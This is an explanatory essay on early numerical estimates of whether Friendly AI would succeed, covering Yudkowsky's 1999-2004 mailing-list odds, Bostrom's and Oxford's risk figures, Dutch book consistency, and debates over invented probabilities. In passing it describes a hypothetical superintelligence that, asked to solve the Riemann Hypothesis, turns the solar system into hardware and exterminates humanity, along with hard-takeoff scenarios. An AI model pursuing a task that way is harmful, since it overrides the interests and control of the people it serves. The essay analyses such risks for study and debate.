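# Early estimates of the chance that Friendly AI succeeds, and the case for and against giving numerical odds on existential outcomes

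## Friendly AI and what its probability of success could mean

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for a superhuman artificial intelligence designed to have good effects on humanity. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, began writing about such machines in the late 1990s for a small group that met mostly on internet mailing lists. They expected machines to overtake human intelligence, possibly within a decade, and thought this would bring an existential outcome, meaning one that decides whether humanity survives and keeps its long-term potential. From 1999 on, people asked them for the odds, and some gave widely differing figures. Yudkowsky came to reject numbers invented by feel, and people have argued since then over whether to state such odds.

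The question "How likely is Friendly AI to succeed?" is difficult partly because it has at least three sensible readings. One person can honestly give a different answer for each, with the largest about sixty times the smallest. To see how, it helps to know what the people making these estimates meant by their terms, and then what a probability means.

### Singularity, seed AI, Friendly AI

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, defined the Singularity as "the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence". Artificial intelligence was only one route to it. Emerson (2004), in the newsletter *The SIAI Voice*, also listed brain-computer interfaces, biological augmentation of the brain, genetic engineering, and brain scans detailed enough to run as computer emulations. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, uses the word a little differently, applying it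 to the explosion of ever greater intelligence that might follow once machines pass humans.

Yudkowsky wanted to build a seed AI, which would start out less intelligent than a human but able to understand and redesign its own program. Each version would be a little better at redesigning than the last, until the AI surpassed human ability. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whom Chalmers quotes. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outperformed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than they can. Yudkowsky used the term "hard takeoff" for a climb from roughly human level to superintelligence that takes days or hours. If that happens, the first seed AI to take off probably determines the outcome for everyone, so any estimate depends mainly on who builds it and whether their design works.

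*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length design study, discusses what it would mean for Friendly AI to work. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" in three senses: a field of study, an AI that someone designed to be Friendly, and an AI that currently is Friendly. An AI designed to be Friendly can turn out not to be, which is why the odds are worth asking about. By Friendliness he meant behavior and outcomes that a human would view as benevolent, regardless of how the AI works internally. An AI can fail to be Friendly without any malice. In one of his examples, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and it converts the solar system into computing hardware for the job, exterminating humanity in the process.

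Yudkowsky weighed this risk against the danger from nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. In 1999 he defined failure as any event that destroys all intelligent life in the solar system, and he counted widespread war and billions of deaths as "at least a partial failure". He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to cause failure, so he wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, before nanotechnological weapons were developed. In 2001 he still called nanotechnology the "deadline" for AI.

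### The Singularity Institute and SL4

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In May 2004 its new executive director, Tyler Emerson, announced that it would produce the world's first artificial general intelligence, a Friendly seed AI. He said the development team had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky, and asked donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts toward a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. The two largest gifts of the previous two months had been $7,000 and $1,200. The Institute's policy was not to start any project with a major potential for existential risk until it had proof that the net result would be good for all of humanity, and its theory of Friendliness was not yet complete enough to start. In January 2013 it renamed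 itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Singularity University had just bought its conference, the Singularity Summit, and MIRI (2013) explained that the two organizations wanted to stop people confusing their names.

The Institute's circle argued on mailing lists. The oldest was the Extropians list, a general futurist forum. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, proposed a new list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, partly because Extropians had complained that there was too little discussion of what to do now. The most relevant list here is SL4, short for "Shock Level 4", which was running by March 2000. Its name comes from Yudkowsky's scale of how much future technology a person can accept without shock. The Foresight Institute, in *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, invited readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance".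 One early SL4 thread, which includes Greg A (2000), *Re: washington post article*, discussed a newspaper report of a prominent technologist's warning that new technologies could cause "something like extinction" within two generations.

*SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, an announcement to the list, describes SL4 as a "topic focus" list. The moderators preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again, so it was not a place for persuading doubters. SL4 warned visitors that even its more relaxed chat room was only "sometimes newbie-friendly". Anyone who posted odds there had probably already accepted that superhuman AI was coming and that it might kill everyone, so the figures show what insiders thought and are not a survey of experts.

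### Credences and frequencies

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. For example, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew writes in *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) that he is 70% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 0.001% sure that his lottery ticket will win.

People often don't know their credence in an event. In *Bayesian Mindset*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggests imagining a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The most a person would pay for the ticket and the least they would sell it for mark the two ends of their credence. Karnofsky tried this with the prediction that fully self-driving cars would be on sale by 2030. He would not pay $80 for the ticket or sell it for $20, so his credence was between 20% and 80%, and he thought 50% a tolerable starting point.

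A probability can also describe a frequency. *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability* uses the standard example of a die, where the probability of a two is one sixth because, in the long run, about one sixth of throws come up two. Pettigrew's belief about the lottery has a frequency like this behind it, but Karnofsky's belief about cars does not, since 2030 will happen only once. Karnofsky disagrees with what he describes as a fairly common view, that nobody should call an event 20% likely without data showing that it happens about 20% of the time, or a tested statistical model that gives 20%. A number with neither frequencies nor a calculation behind it is an invented probability. The first superhuman AI will also arrive only once, so there is no frequency to base its odds on.

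Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster says "30% chance of rain" on a hundred days and it rains on about thirty of them, she is well calibrated. It takes many forecasts to show this, and a single wet day doesn't show that 30% was wrong. A well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who said "30%" every morning would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

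When people do have past cases to compare with a new one, they have to choose which to use. The set they choose is called a reference class. For example, a sixty-year-old who smokes and runs marathons would get three different estimates of her chance of reaching eighty from the records for sixty-year-olds, for smokers and for runners. Hájek (2011), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, points out that the right class for his own longevity intuitively depends on all the relevant evidence, but it is unclear what counts as relevant until one already has some probabilities.

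An outside view is a forecast based on the record of similar cases, called a reference class, ignoring the details of the case at hand. A couple planning a new kitchen might add up the weeks for plumbing, tiling and cabinets and estimate six weeks. To take the outside view, they would instead ask ten friends how long their kitchens took, and might learn that four months was typical. This works well for kitchens because there are many to compare. For the first superhuman AI, a forecaster would have to choose whether to compare it with new technologies, new weapons, or the arrival of a more intelligent species, and that choice strongly affects the forecast.

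### Why odds should at least be consistent

Philosophers commonly ask that a person's credences fit together, wherever they come from. Their best-known reason is the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss whatever happens. The argument starts from the same link between belief and price as Karnofsky's ticket. As 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) presents it, someone whose credence in a claim is X/Y should treat as fair any bet that costs X dollars and pays Y dollars if the claim is true.

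The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person whose credence that a statement is true is 0.51 and whose credence that it is false is also 0.51. She will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $1.02 to get $1. If each credence were 0.49, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for 98 cents, and she would lose two cents. A bookmaker can guarantee her a loss this way unless her two credences add up to exactly one.

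The general theorem, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's longer entry of the same title, is that if odds break any of the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss for one side. The axioms are that no probability is below zero, that a logical certainty has probability one, and that when two claims cannot both be true, the probability of one or the other is the sum of their separate probabilities. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no such set of bets exists for odds that obey the axioms.

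That converse also means that the argument places only a weak constraint on a person's probabilities. The bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit against someone who puts survival at 95% and extinction at 5%, or against someone who reverses those numbers. The theorem tests only whether a person's probabilities are consistent with each other, and consistent probabilities can still be wrong.

Some philosophers doubt that the argument proves even this much. A person with inconsistent odds can decline to bet. A bookmaker could also reverse each bet and hand her a sure gain, which Hájek calls a "Czech book". He found, however, that this objection fails if people accept favorable bets as well as exactly fair ones. The loss is also certain only if both sides place and settle the bets, and after human extinction nobody would be around to collect. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who originated the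 argument, both understood incoherent credences as a kind of inconsistency. For existential outcomes, that seems the better way to read the argument, with the bets serving to illustrate the inconsistency.

### Three different odds of success

Suppose a small project has a 5% chance of building the first superhuman AI. If it does, its design has a 40% chance of working, meaning that humanity survives. If anyone else builds the first one, their design has a 30% chance of working. Suppose also that someone is certain to build one, and that the first one determines the outcome. These numbers are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

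| Quantity | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival probability | The chance that humanity comes through the arrival of superhuman AI, whoever builds it | 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.3 | 30.5% |
| Project success probability | The chance that this one project builds a Friendly AI | 0.05 × 0.4 | 2% |
| Counterfactual contribution | Survival probability with the project, minus survival probability without it | 30.5% − 30% | 0.5 percentage points |

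The last row depends on what happens if the project never exists. In this example, somebody else would then be certain to be first, and the chance of survival would be 30%. If *p* is the project's chance of being first, *a* is the chance that its design works and *b* is the chance that a rival's does, the project's contribution to the chance of survival is *p*(*a* − *b*).

Someone with exactly these beliefs could give the odds as "about 30%", "2%" or "half a percent", and each answer would leave a very different impression. Raising the chance that eight billion people survive by half a percentage point would save forty million lives in expectation, even though the figure sounds like a reason to give up.

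The three probabilities must be consistent with one another. Suppose the same person put survival at 50% but kept their other beliefs. A bookmaker could sell them a $100 ticket on survival for $50, and buy from them a $100 ticket on "the project is first and its design works" for $2 and another on "someone else is first and theirs works" for $28.50. If humanity survives, the $100 payments cancel out. If it doesn't, no ticket pays. Either way, the bookmaker gains $19.50, at least on paper.

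The three numbers need not move together, though. The Institute's policy of waiting for proof before starting plausibly makes a project less likely to be first and its design more likely to work. If *p* falls to 2% and *a* rises to 90%, the project's chance of success drops from 2% to 1.8%, but its contribution more than doubles, to 1.2 percentage points. If the project is instead careless and its design has only a 20% chance of working, it still has a 1% chance of success, but humanity's chance of a good outcome would be half a percentage point higher without it.

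The formula also leaves out any help the project gives to other people's designs. If its published work raises everyone else's chance from 30% to 31%, the chance of survival rises to 31.45%. The project's contribution is then 1.45 percentage points, nearly three times what it was, even though its own odds haven't changed. This omission matters for an organization that wrote as much as the Singularity Institute did.

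The formula also doesn't cover a world in which nobody builds a superhuman AI for a long time, which was the comparison Yudkowsky had in mind when he worried about nanotechnology. In 2001 he conceded that developing a transhuman AI carried risks but argued that it was still better than the alternative, because success in Friendly AI would improve humanity's chances with nanotechnology much more than success with nanotechnology would improve its chances with Friendly AI. This is a claim about how much Friendly AI would help, so a person could accept it while thinking that survival was likely or very unlikely, and without believing that the Institute would be the one to succeed.

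## The numbers given between 1999 and 2008

Most of the early odds come from mailing-list messages that Yudkowsky wrote at 19 or 20, usually in the middle of an argument. They refer to several different events, and "30%" appears once as the upper limit on humanity's chances and once as the minimum chance an AI design could offer. For comparison, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put a lower limit on the chance of an existential disaster in *Existential Risks* (2002), and a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks surveyed its participants.

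| Date | Who | Figure | The chance of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | Yudkowsky | "no more than a 30% chance", "probably less" | Humanity survives, counting every danger |
| March 1999 | Yudkowsky | "a fifty-fifty coinflip" | Superintelligent beings treat humanity well, if they arise |
| October 1999 | Yudkowsky | 10% to 60% | Probably that humanity survives a Singularity |
| March 2000 | Yudkowsky | "at least 30%" | One kind of AI works |
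| 2001 | Yudkowsky | 5% | The program Eurisko takes off when first run |
| 2002 | Bostrom | At least 25% | An existential disaster of any kind, with no end date |
| 2008 | Oxford conference | 19% (median) | Human extinction before 2100 |

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave figures of 1% and 20% in 2004, and Yudkowsky later gave "larger than 10%". These figures came out of disputes about whether to state odds at all.

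### "No more than a 30% chance"

The 30% figure comes from a thread on the Extropians list called "Yudkowsky's AI (again)". Den Otter, a regular opponent of Yudkowsky's, quoted it in a reply of 25 March 1999. Yudkowsky had written that without some kind of transhuman intelligence "real soon", "we're dead meat", and that he currently estimated a 30% chance of most of humanity "making it". He thought the most realistic dates were 2020 for a seed AI to reach superintelligence and before 2015 for a "nanowar", fought with nanotechnological weapons. The earliest possible dates he gave were 2006 for the success of Elisson, his own planned AI project, and 2003 for nanowar. Lyle Burkhead, another member of the list, quoted the same dates in a post that Yudkowsky answered.

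This is the probability that humanity survives, taking every required step into account. On the realistic dates, the war comes at least five years before the AI, so humanity survives only if the AI is early or the war is late, and then only if the AI turns out well. Yudkowsky gave separate odds for that last step, calling "our treatment at the hands of the Powers" a fifty-fifty coinflip in a passage that Billy Brown quoted on 26 March. "Powers" was the list's word for superintelligent beings, whether they began as AIs or as enhanced humans. Yudkowsky added that, even after allowing for everything that had to happen first, this coinflip offered about ten times the chance of all the other happy outcomes combined.

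We can roughly reconstruct his beliefs from these statements. If the total was 30% and the Powers accounted for ten elevenths of it, they contributed about 27 percentage points. With a coinflip at the end, Powers would have to arrive before the nanowar about 55% of the time. That is optimistic given his own dates, which put the war first. If Powers arrived first only 40% of the time, the total would be about 22%, which fits his "probably less". But he gave no such calculation in these messages, and the 30% looks like an invented probability.

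Yudkowsky used the coinflip to express ignorance, writing "I just don't know" beside it. In January 2000 den Otter argued that, without hard data either way, people had to assume a 50% chance that AIs would cause human extinction. "That's good enough for me!" Yudkowsky answered. But ignorance doesn't justify 50% over other numbers. Somebody who divided the possibilities into kind, hostile and indifferent Powers, and knew nothing about which was most likely, could just as reasonably give one third to each. Humanity's chance of survival would then be one third, or two thirds if indifferent Powers would leave people alone.

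### Why poor odds were a reason to hurry

Yudkowsky favored rushing to build AI, even with a 50% chance that it would kill everyone, because he thought the alternative was worse. In January 1999 he told the list that "humanity's primary hope of survival lies in a quick kill via AI". He argued that nanotechnological weapons would be more destructive than nuclear ones, would need less visible preparation, and would give a bigger advantage to whoever struck first, so the threat of retaliation wouldn't keep the peace. He dismissed the proposed defenses as unrealistic. Brown thought this was too gloomy. He said that even a full nuclear war would only set industry back to its level before the Second World War for a couple of decades, and the Singularity would come afterwards. Yudkowsky doubted that humanity would have better odds on the second attempt, because he guessed that nanotechnology would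 recover faster than the internet.

*The Plan to Singularity* is Yudkowsky's plan for winning this race. Its dates of 2005 to 2010 were targets rather than forecasts. He called 2010 "the probable deadline for beating other, more destructive technologies into play" and said it wasn't the most likely date. AI and nanotechnology might both develop more slowly, but he didn't think anyone could count on having until 2020. To go faster, he wanted programmers around the world to build the AI's core as free, open-source software, and companies to build an industry on top of it. The institute he proposed would start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people, which he admitted might be too few to meet either date.

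Within about a year, the deadline had become a forecast. After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky marked much of the plan as obsolete because he now thought a private team might build a seed AI with fewer resources. The Institute's best guess at the time was that its own AI would pass human intelligence "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". It warned that this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding.

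Yudkowsky argued for haste most clearly in his reply to den Otter on 25 March 1999. Den Otter wanted to delay the Singularity by almost any means until he could become a Power himself, and to wait on Mars until the danger passed. Yudkowsky put the chance of the Mars plan working at effectively zero. He argued that if AI Powers were hostile, Powers that had once been human would almost certainly be hostile too, so only the first person to become one would benefit. Den Otter's chance of being that person, by Yudkowsky's estimate, was nominally one in six billion and at most one in a hundred. Since every year of delay also made a "killing war" more likely, Yudkowsky concluded that "almost regardless" of how likely AI was to be benevolent, den Otter would do best by creating an AI Power as fast as possible.

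To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an AI has a 10% chance of being benevolent. If people hurry, it has a 60% chance of arriving before the nanowar, so humanity's chance of survival is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%. If they go slowly, those chances fall to 30% and 3%. Hurrying would also double the chance of survival if benevolence were 1% or 90% likely, because the chance of benevolence cancels out of the comparison.

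It cancels only if going slowly doesn't make the AI any more likely to be benevolent. If the extra years of work raised that chance from 10% to 40%, the slow route would give 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%, and hurrying would be a terrible mistake. Yudkowsky did make the assumption he needed. In October 1999 he wrote that if benevolent Powers were possible at all, it would be because nothing stood in the way of creating them, and "not because we mounted a heroic effort and overcame the resistance". On that view, a careful project is better than a careless one only if it is faster. In the earlier formula, *a* equals *b*, and the project can make a difference only by arriving before nanotechnology. This contradicts the idea behind Friendly AI, that a designer can make a good outcome more likely. In December 2004 Yudkowsky told SL4 that earlier in life he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence"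 of superintelligences. "Inevitable" is more confident than his coinflip of 1999, so either he had once been surer or he remembered himself as surer than he was.

Brown also wanted to hurry, even though he disagreed with Yudkowsky about nearly all the odds. He gave humanity a very good chance of surviving without an early seed AI, and saw little chance that the Singularity would be bad for people. He thought that if improving intelligence was easy, an AI would quickly move on to technologies so exotic that it would have no reason to care about its supply of atoms, and that if improvement was hard, no single Power would dominate. He still wanted to hurry because people would go on dying until somebody achieved practical immortality.

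In March 2000 Yudkowsky tried to settle the argument with den Otter by arithmetic alone. He gave at least a 30% chance of success to a "Sysop Mind", a proposed AI that would oversee everyone as a system operator oversees a computer network. Without one, he thought uploading (transferring a human mind into a computer) had at most a 0.1% chance of working for any given person, even once the technology existed. He compared the options to two boxes, one with a 30% chance of survival and the other with 0.1%. He told readers that they "just need to know the numbers" and should ignore their instincts and what was inside the boxes.

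Those numbers measure different things. The 30% is the chance that a design works once built, leaving out whether anyone would build it in time. The 0.1% is one person's chance of surviving, and humanity could survive even if most individuals didn't. This "at least 30%" is also consistent with the "no more than 30%" of a year before, since a design with a 50% chance of working and a 50% chance of being ready in time gives humanity a 25% chance. Still, the comparison doesn't need much precision. If the first figure were ten times too high and the second ten times too low, the boxes would hold 3% and 1%, and the first would still be better.

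A year later, in a 2001 message, Yudkowsky gave a more general reason to care about the size of a risk. He complained that people like Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had warned that new technologies might wipe out humanity, treated a 60% existential risk and a 20% one as identical total disasters. Someone who does that has no reason to choose the 20% option, and may end up with the 60% one. This is a good argument for comparing risks, but it doesn't show that anyone could tell which option had the lower risk.

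### Between 10% and 60%

Yudkowsky gave the widest of his early estimates on 21 October 1999, in an answer to Xiaoguang Li. Li had summarized Yudkowsky's case for creating a Power, and Yudkowsky approved the summary. But Li doubted that a Power would improve humanity's chances. He put the odds of surviving a Singularity well below 50%, because he thought it more than 99% likely that humanity would not be significant to a Power, and would perhaps matter less to it than a virus particle does to a person. "I honestly don't know. I really don't", Yudkowsky answered. He said he certainly wouldn't put "the probability" below 10% or above 60%, though he might be missing something either way.

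Li had mentioned two probabilities, and Yudkowsky didn't specify which he meant. If he meant the chance that humanity survives, the range is 10% to 60%. If he meant the chance that humanity is insignificant to a Power, and insignificance means death, then survival is 40% to 90% likely. The first reading is more natural, because Li had asked about survival and because it is closer to what Yudkowsky had been saying all year. On either reading, the figure applies only if a Power arises. If an AI had an even chance of arriving before the nanowar, and nothing else could save humanity, then 10% to 60% would become 5% to 30% overall, and 30% was also his limit from March.

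He was so unsure because of a version of the old puzzle about why there is no sign of other civilizations. He thought that at least a few hundred thousand intelligent species must already have existed in the universe. None of the outcomes he could imagine for the Singularity could have happened that many times before, so he concluded that everybody, himself included, was leaving out some basic factor. He suspected that people in the twentieth century couldn't even phrase the question properly. Such a gap in understanding would justify a wide range, but it also makes the limits of the range hard to defend, because it's unclear why he could rule out 5% or 80% if some unknown factor decides the outcome.

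### Eurisko, Bostrom and the Oxford survey

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko discovered rules of thumb for solving problems and could revise its own rules. It did well at tasks from game-playing to chip design, and Yudkowsky considered it the best existing example of a seed AI. In 2001, he estimated on SL4 that Eurisko had a 5% risk of taking off when Lenat first ran it, based on what anyone could have known at the time. The estimate covers a hard takeoff with a good or bad outcome, so it is neither a survival probability nor the chance of building a Friendly AI.

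Eurisko came nowhere near taking off, but that doesn't refute the 5%, since Yudkowsky thought it 95% likely that nothing would happen. If someone knows that a large enough lump of the right uranium can explode, but has no idea how large, it is sensible for them to worry about a small one. Bostrom makes the same point with the first atomic bomb, which some people involved feared would ignite the atmosphere. That turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk, because by "probability" he means a credence, and the people deciding whether to detonate the bomb couldn't be sure it wouldn't happen.

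The figure is open to criticism even given only what people knew then. Eurisko ran on very weak computers and could change itself only in limited ways. A person who gave 5% to every new self-modifying program would expect about one in twenty to take off, and none of the AI programs of that era did. Neither did Cyc, Lenat's later and much larger project. This suggests that 5% was too high, though anyone who says so now has the benefit of hindsight.

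Bostrom's own estimate covers much more than AI, and it includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of their potential. He wrote that setting the probability of an existential disaster lower than 25% would be misguided, that the best estimate might be considerably higher, and that the subject would deserve serious effort even at about 1%. Because some of these disasters leave people alive, his 25% does not imply a 75% chance of survival.

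Bostrom also ranked the ways in which intelligent life might suddenly go extinct. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He offered this order as a starting point for discussion rather than a firm claim. He agreed with Yudkowsky that it would be better to get superintelligence before nanotechnology, and for much the same reason.

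Outside this circle, the astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that civilization had no better than even odds of lasting the century, though the end of civilization is again a different event from extinction. In the Oxford survey five years later, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. The median for extinction caused by superintelligent AI was 5%, the same as for nanotechnological weapons. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, and most of them seem to have been specialists in a single risk. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, who wrote up the informal survey, advised taking the results with a grain of salt.

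The 5% sounds far more hopeful than Yudkowsky's coinflip partly because the question allowed for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence before 2100. A respondent who thought there was a one in four chance that superintelligence would arrive by then, and a one in five chance that it would kill everyone if it did, would have answered 5%. The coinflip is comparable to the one in five, since both assume that a superintelligence is built.

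### How the early figures held up

All of Yudkowsky's dates have passed. There was no nanowar in 2003 or by 2015, Elisson didn't succeed in 2006, and no seed AI reached superintelligence in 2020. The AI date looks much better in hindsight than the nanotechnology dates, because AI has advanced very quickly since 2020, whereas nobody has built the self-replicating weapons he feared. But AI advanced by a route he had explicitly rejected. In *The Plan to Singularity* he wrote that a seed AI would need a tremendous amount of brilliant programming, and was not a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". Modern AI systems owe much to fairly simple learning methods, enormous computing power and a lot of data.

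The odds are harder to grade. Suppose one person in 1999 had given humanity a 30% chance of surviving the next twenty years and another had given it 95%. Humanity's survival favors the second estimate by about three to one. That is much weaker evidence than a missed date, and some people would discount it further because nobody would have been around to record the opposite result. Yudkowsky also attached no end date to his 30%. Nobody has yet built a Power, so there is still no way to tell whether the coinflip estimate of 50% was too high or too low.

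In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) used this record to argue that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. By then Yudkowsky was publicly treating death by AI as virtually certain. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential disaster from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he still considered extremely high.

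Garfinkel's clearest example was nanotechnology. In an essay he last revised at about twenty, Yudkowsky had guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to cause extinction by default. Garfinkel admitted that it might be unfair to bring up something so old. But he thought it was informative because, like Yudkowsky's later view of AI, it was a confident outlying prediction that a new technology would soon kill everyone. His second example was that the Institute had expected to build a transhuman AI by about 2010 and had high hopes for Flare, a programming language it sponsored for the purpose.

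Garfinkel's other examples are more debatable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had imagined a small team making a few deep discoveries and creating a seed AI in a basement. Garfinkel thought the importance of computing power and data since then was evidence against this picture, though he granted that Hanson had also favored an unsuccessful approach, Cyc. He also criticized the roughly 50% chance of doom that Yudkowsky recalled holding around the early 2010s. He thought the arguments had too many gaps to support such a high figure, which could be true even if the figure was right.

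Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He also put about a 50% chance on later wanting to correct something in the post. Nobody can measure calibration from a list of misses, but the list does support the narrower claim that Yudkowsky had more than once been too confident about which technology would come next and how soon. After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he had not supported his main claim about deference well enough, and that he should either have defended it more explicitly or presented the post only as some evidence about reliability.

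The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to the method. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought a mixed record is "the price of entry" for someone breaking new ground. People who make few bold claims have few failures to find. Ngo thought others should look to Yudkowsky mainly for which ideas to take seriously, and worry less about his exact credences. Garfinkel replied that innovative thinkers don't necessarily have trustworthy credences, and that by 2022 his intended readers already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the risk was 5% or 99%.

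Ngo argued with an example that this matters less than it seems. In it, an organization's value depends on a few of Yudkowsky's key claims, which Yudkowsky thinks are 90% likely and other researchers think are 10% likely. A funder who gives Yudkowsky no special weight uses roughly 10%. Another funder halves Yudkowsky's estimate to 45%, then weights it at 30% and the other researchers' estimate at 70%. The result is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20%. The organization looks about twice as valuable to the second funder, and Ngo thought that a factor of two should rarely change a decision in a field as uncertain as AI safety.

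Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the differences could be far larger. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic helps in only one world in ten thousand, so the value of that work falls by a factor of ten thousand. If AI is less than 50% likely to kill everyone, the value falls by less than a factor of two. Ngo answered that a funder can't adopt Yudkowsky's view of the danger without also adopting his view that money could do little about it. That is a fair reply about where to send the money, but Shah's arithmetic still implies that precision matters most when the probability is close to 100%. Raising the chance that AI kills everyone from 30% to 60% cuts the value of the pandemic work by less than half, while raising it from 99% to 99.99% cuts the value a hundredfold.

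## The argument against invented probabilities

In 1999 Yudkowsky said that how superintelligent beings would treat humanity was a fifty-fifty coinflip. By January 2004 he was telling SL4 that people should stop making up numbers like that. He was answering Ben Goertzel, who had proposed dispersing many AIs widely through space. Goertzel argued that this made sense if, as he thought possible, it was "significantly easier" to engineer an AI with a 20% or 1% chance of being Friendly than one with a 99.99% chance.

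Yudkowsky replied on 8 January with six numbered objections and developed the same view in a 2008 essay. Some of the objections are very good. The most sweeping, that a person who can't calculate a probability doesn't know it, is much harder to defend.

### Twenty tries at 20%

Yudkowsky began by doubting that a 1% chance of success would be much easier to achieve than a 99.99% chance. He argued that to have even a 1% chance, a builder must already have solved 99% of the problem, just as nobody could build a machine with a 1% chance of being an internal combustion engine without knowing nearly everything about engines. That seems right, but the remaining work could still be large. Suppose a Friendly AI needs a hundred independent steps to go right. A builder who gets each step right 95.5% of the time has a 1% chance overall. To reach 99.99%, she has to reduce her failure rate per step from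 4.5% to about one in a million. So a design with a 1% chance could require most of the understanding, and one with a 99.99% chance could still be far harder to achieve, which is all Goertzel had suggested.

Yudkowsky then supposed that someone did build an AI with a real 1% chance of being Friendly. He doubted that its maker could work that number out. She would have to know exactly what counts as Friendly, which parts of a badly assembled program it depends on, and how much each part contributes. He thought this took enormously more skill than building an AI with a 99.99% chance. Similarly, an engineer who wants a bridge to stand can choose a simple shape and use far more steel than she needs, but to find out whether a rickety bridge has a 1% or a 3% chance of surviving a storm, she has to understand every bad weld. Yudkowsky added that NASA had flown many successful shuttle missions while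 getting the odds of failure badly wrong.

This is a strong reply to anyone who claims to have calculated the 1%. But people can learn a probability without understanding what produces it. A hospital can find by counting that an operation works 20% of the time, even if none of its surgeons know why. The first superhuman AI would have no earlier cases to count, so its maker would have neither a calculation nor a frequency.

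Yudkowsky expected her to fall back instead on the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favor any of them. He told a story about a man who was interviewed by television crews when Australia was starting its national lottery, and who put his chances of winning at 50/50 because "either I win or I don't". The principle justifies giving every ticket the same chance, since a fair draw treats them all alike, but it doesn't justify giving "win" and "lose" the same chance, because millions of tickets lose.

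Yudkowsky's own coinflip of 1999 looks like the same mistake. The criticism fits Goertzel less well. He had offered 20% and 1% as examples, followed by "(say)", and neither figure comes from splitting the odds evenly between Friendly and not Friendly. He also wasn't especially keen on made-up odds. Less than six weeks later, in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) asked whether people's choices now would affect the world after superhuman AI or whether the outcome would be the same regardless, and wrote that he had "no idea how to assess the probabilities".

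Yudkowsky's fourth objection was that made-up probabilities have almost no relation to reality, according to extensive research on calibration. He added that anyone who puts the chance of a hard takeoff at a million to one is implying that they could answer a million equally difficult questions and get at most one wrong. Hardly anyone who gives such odds has considered whether they could.

Yudkowsky's last two objections are related, and they are the strongest against Goertzel's plan. He pointed out that plausibility is not frequency. Someone who weighs the evidence and ends up 95% sure that 2 + 2 = 4 doesn't think it is true on 19 occasions out of 20. Similarly, a 20% credence that a design is Friendly doesn't mean that one copy in five will be. He wrote that "a million copies of it don't have independent chances of success", because if the design has a fatal flaw, every copy has it.

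If twenty AIs each have an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that they all fail is 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. If they are copies that succeed or fail together, it is 80%.

| Chance that one AI is Friendly | Chance of at least one Friendly AI in twenty independent tries | Chance of at least one Friendly AI among twenty identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.8% | 20% |
| 1% | 18.2% | 1% |

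Yudkowsky illustrated the error with a man who buys a lottery ticket and persuades himself that he has a 20% chance of winning. The man plans to put the ticket under a hat and lift the hat once he knows the winning number. If the ticket hasn't won, he will put the hat back and try again. He calculates that twenty tries will give him a 99% chance of winning.

Real AIs would probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the theory behind the design has a 25% chance of being right, and that if it is right, each AI has an 80% chance of being Friendly, with unrelated accidents ruining the rest. One AI then has a 20% chance of being Friendly, as before. Twenty AIs have about a 25% chance of including a Friendly one, and so do a million, because building more AIs doesn't make the theory more likely to be right. To raise the chance above 25%, people would need AIs based on really different theories,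 which are much harder to come up with than copies are to make.

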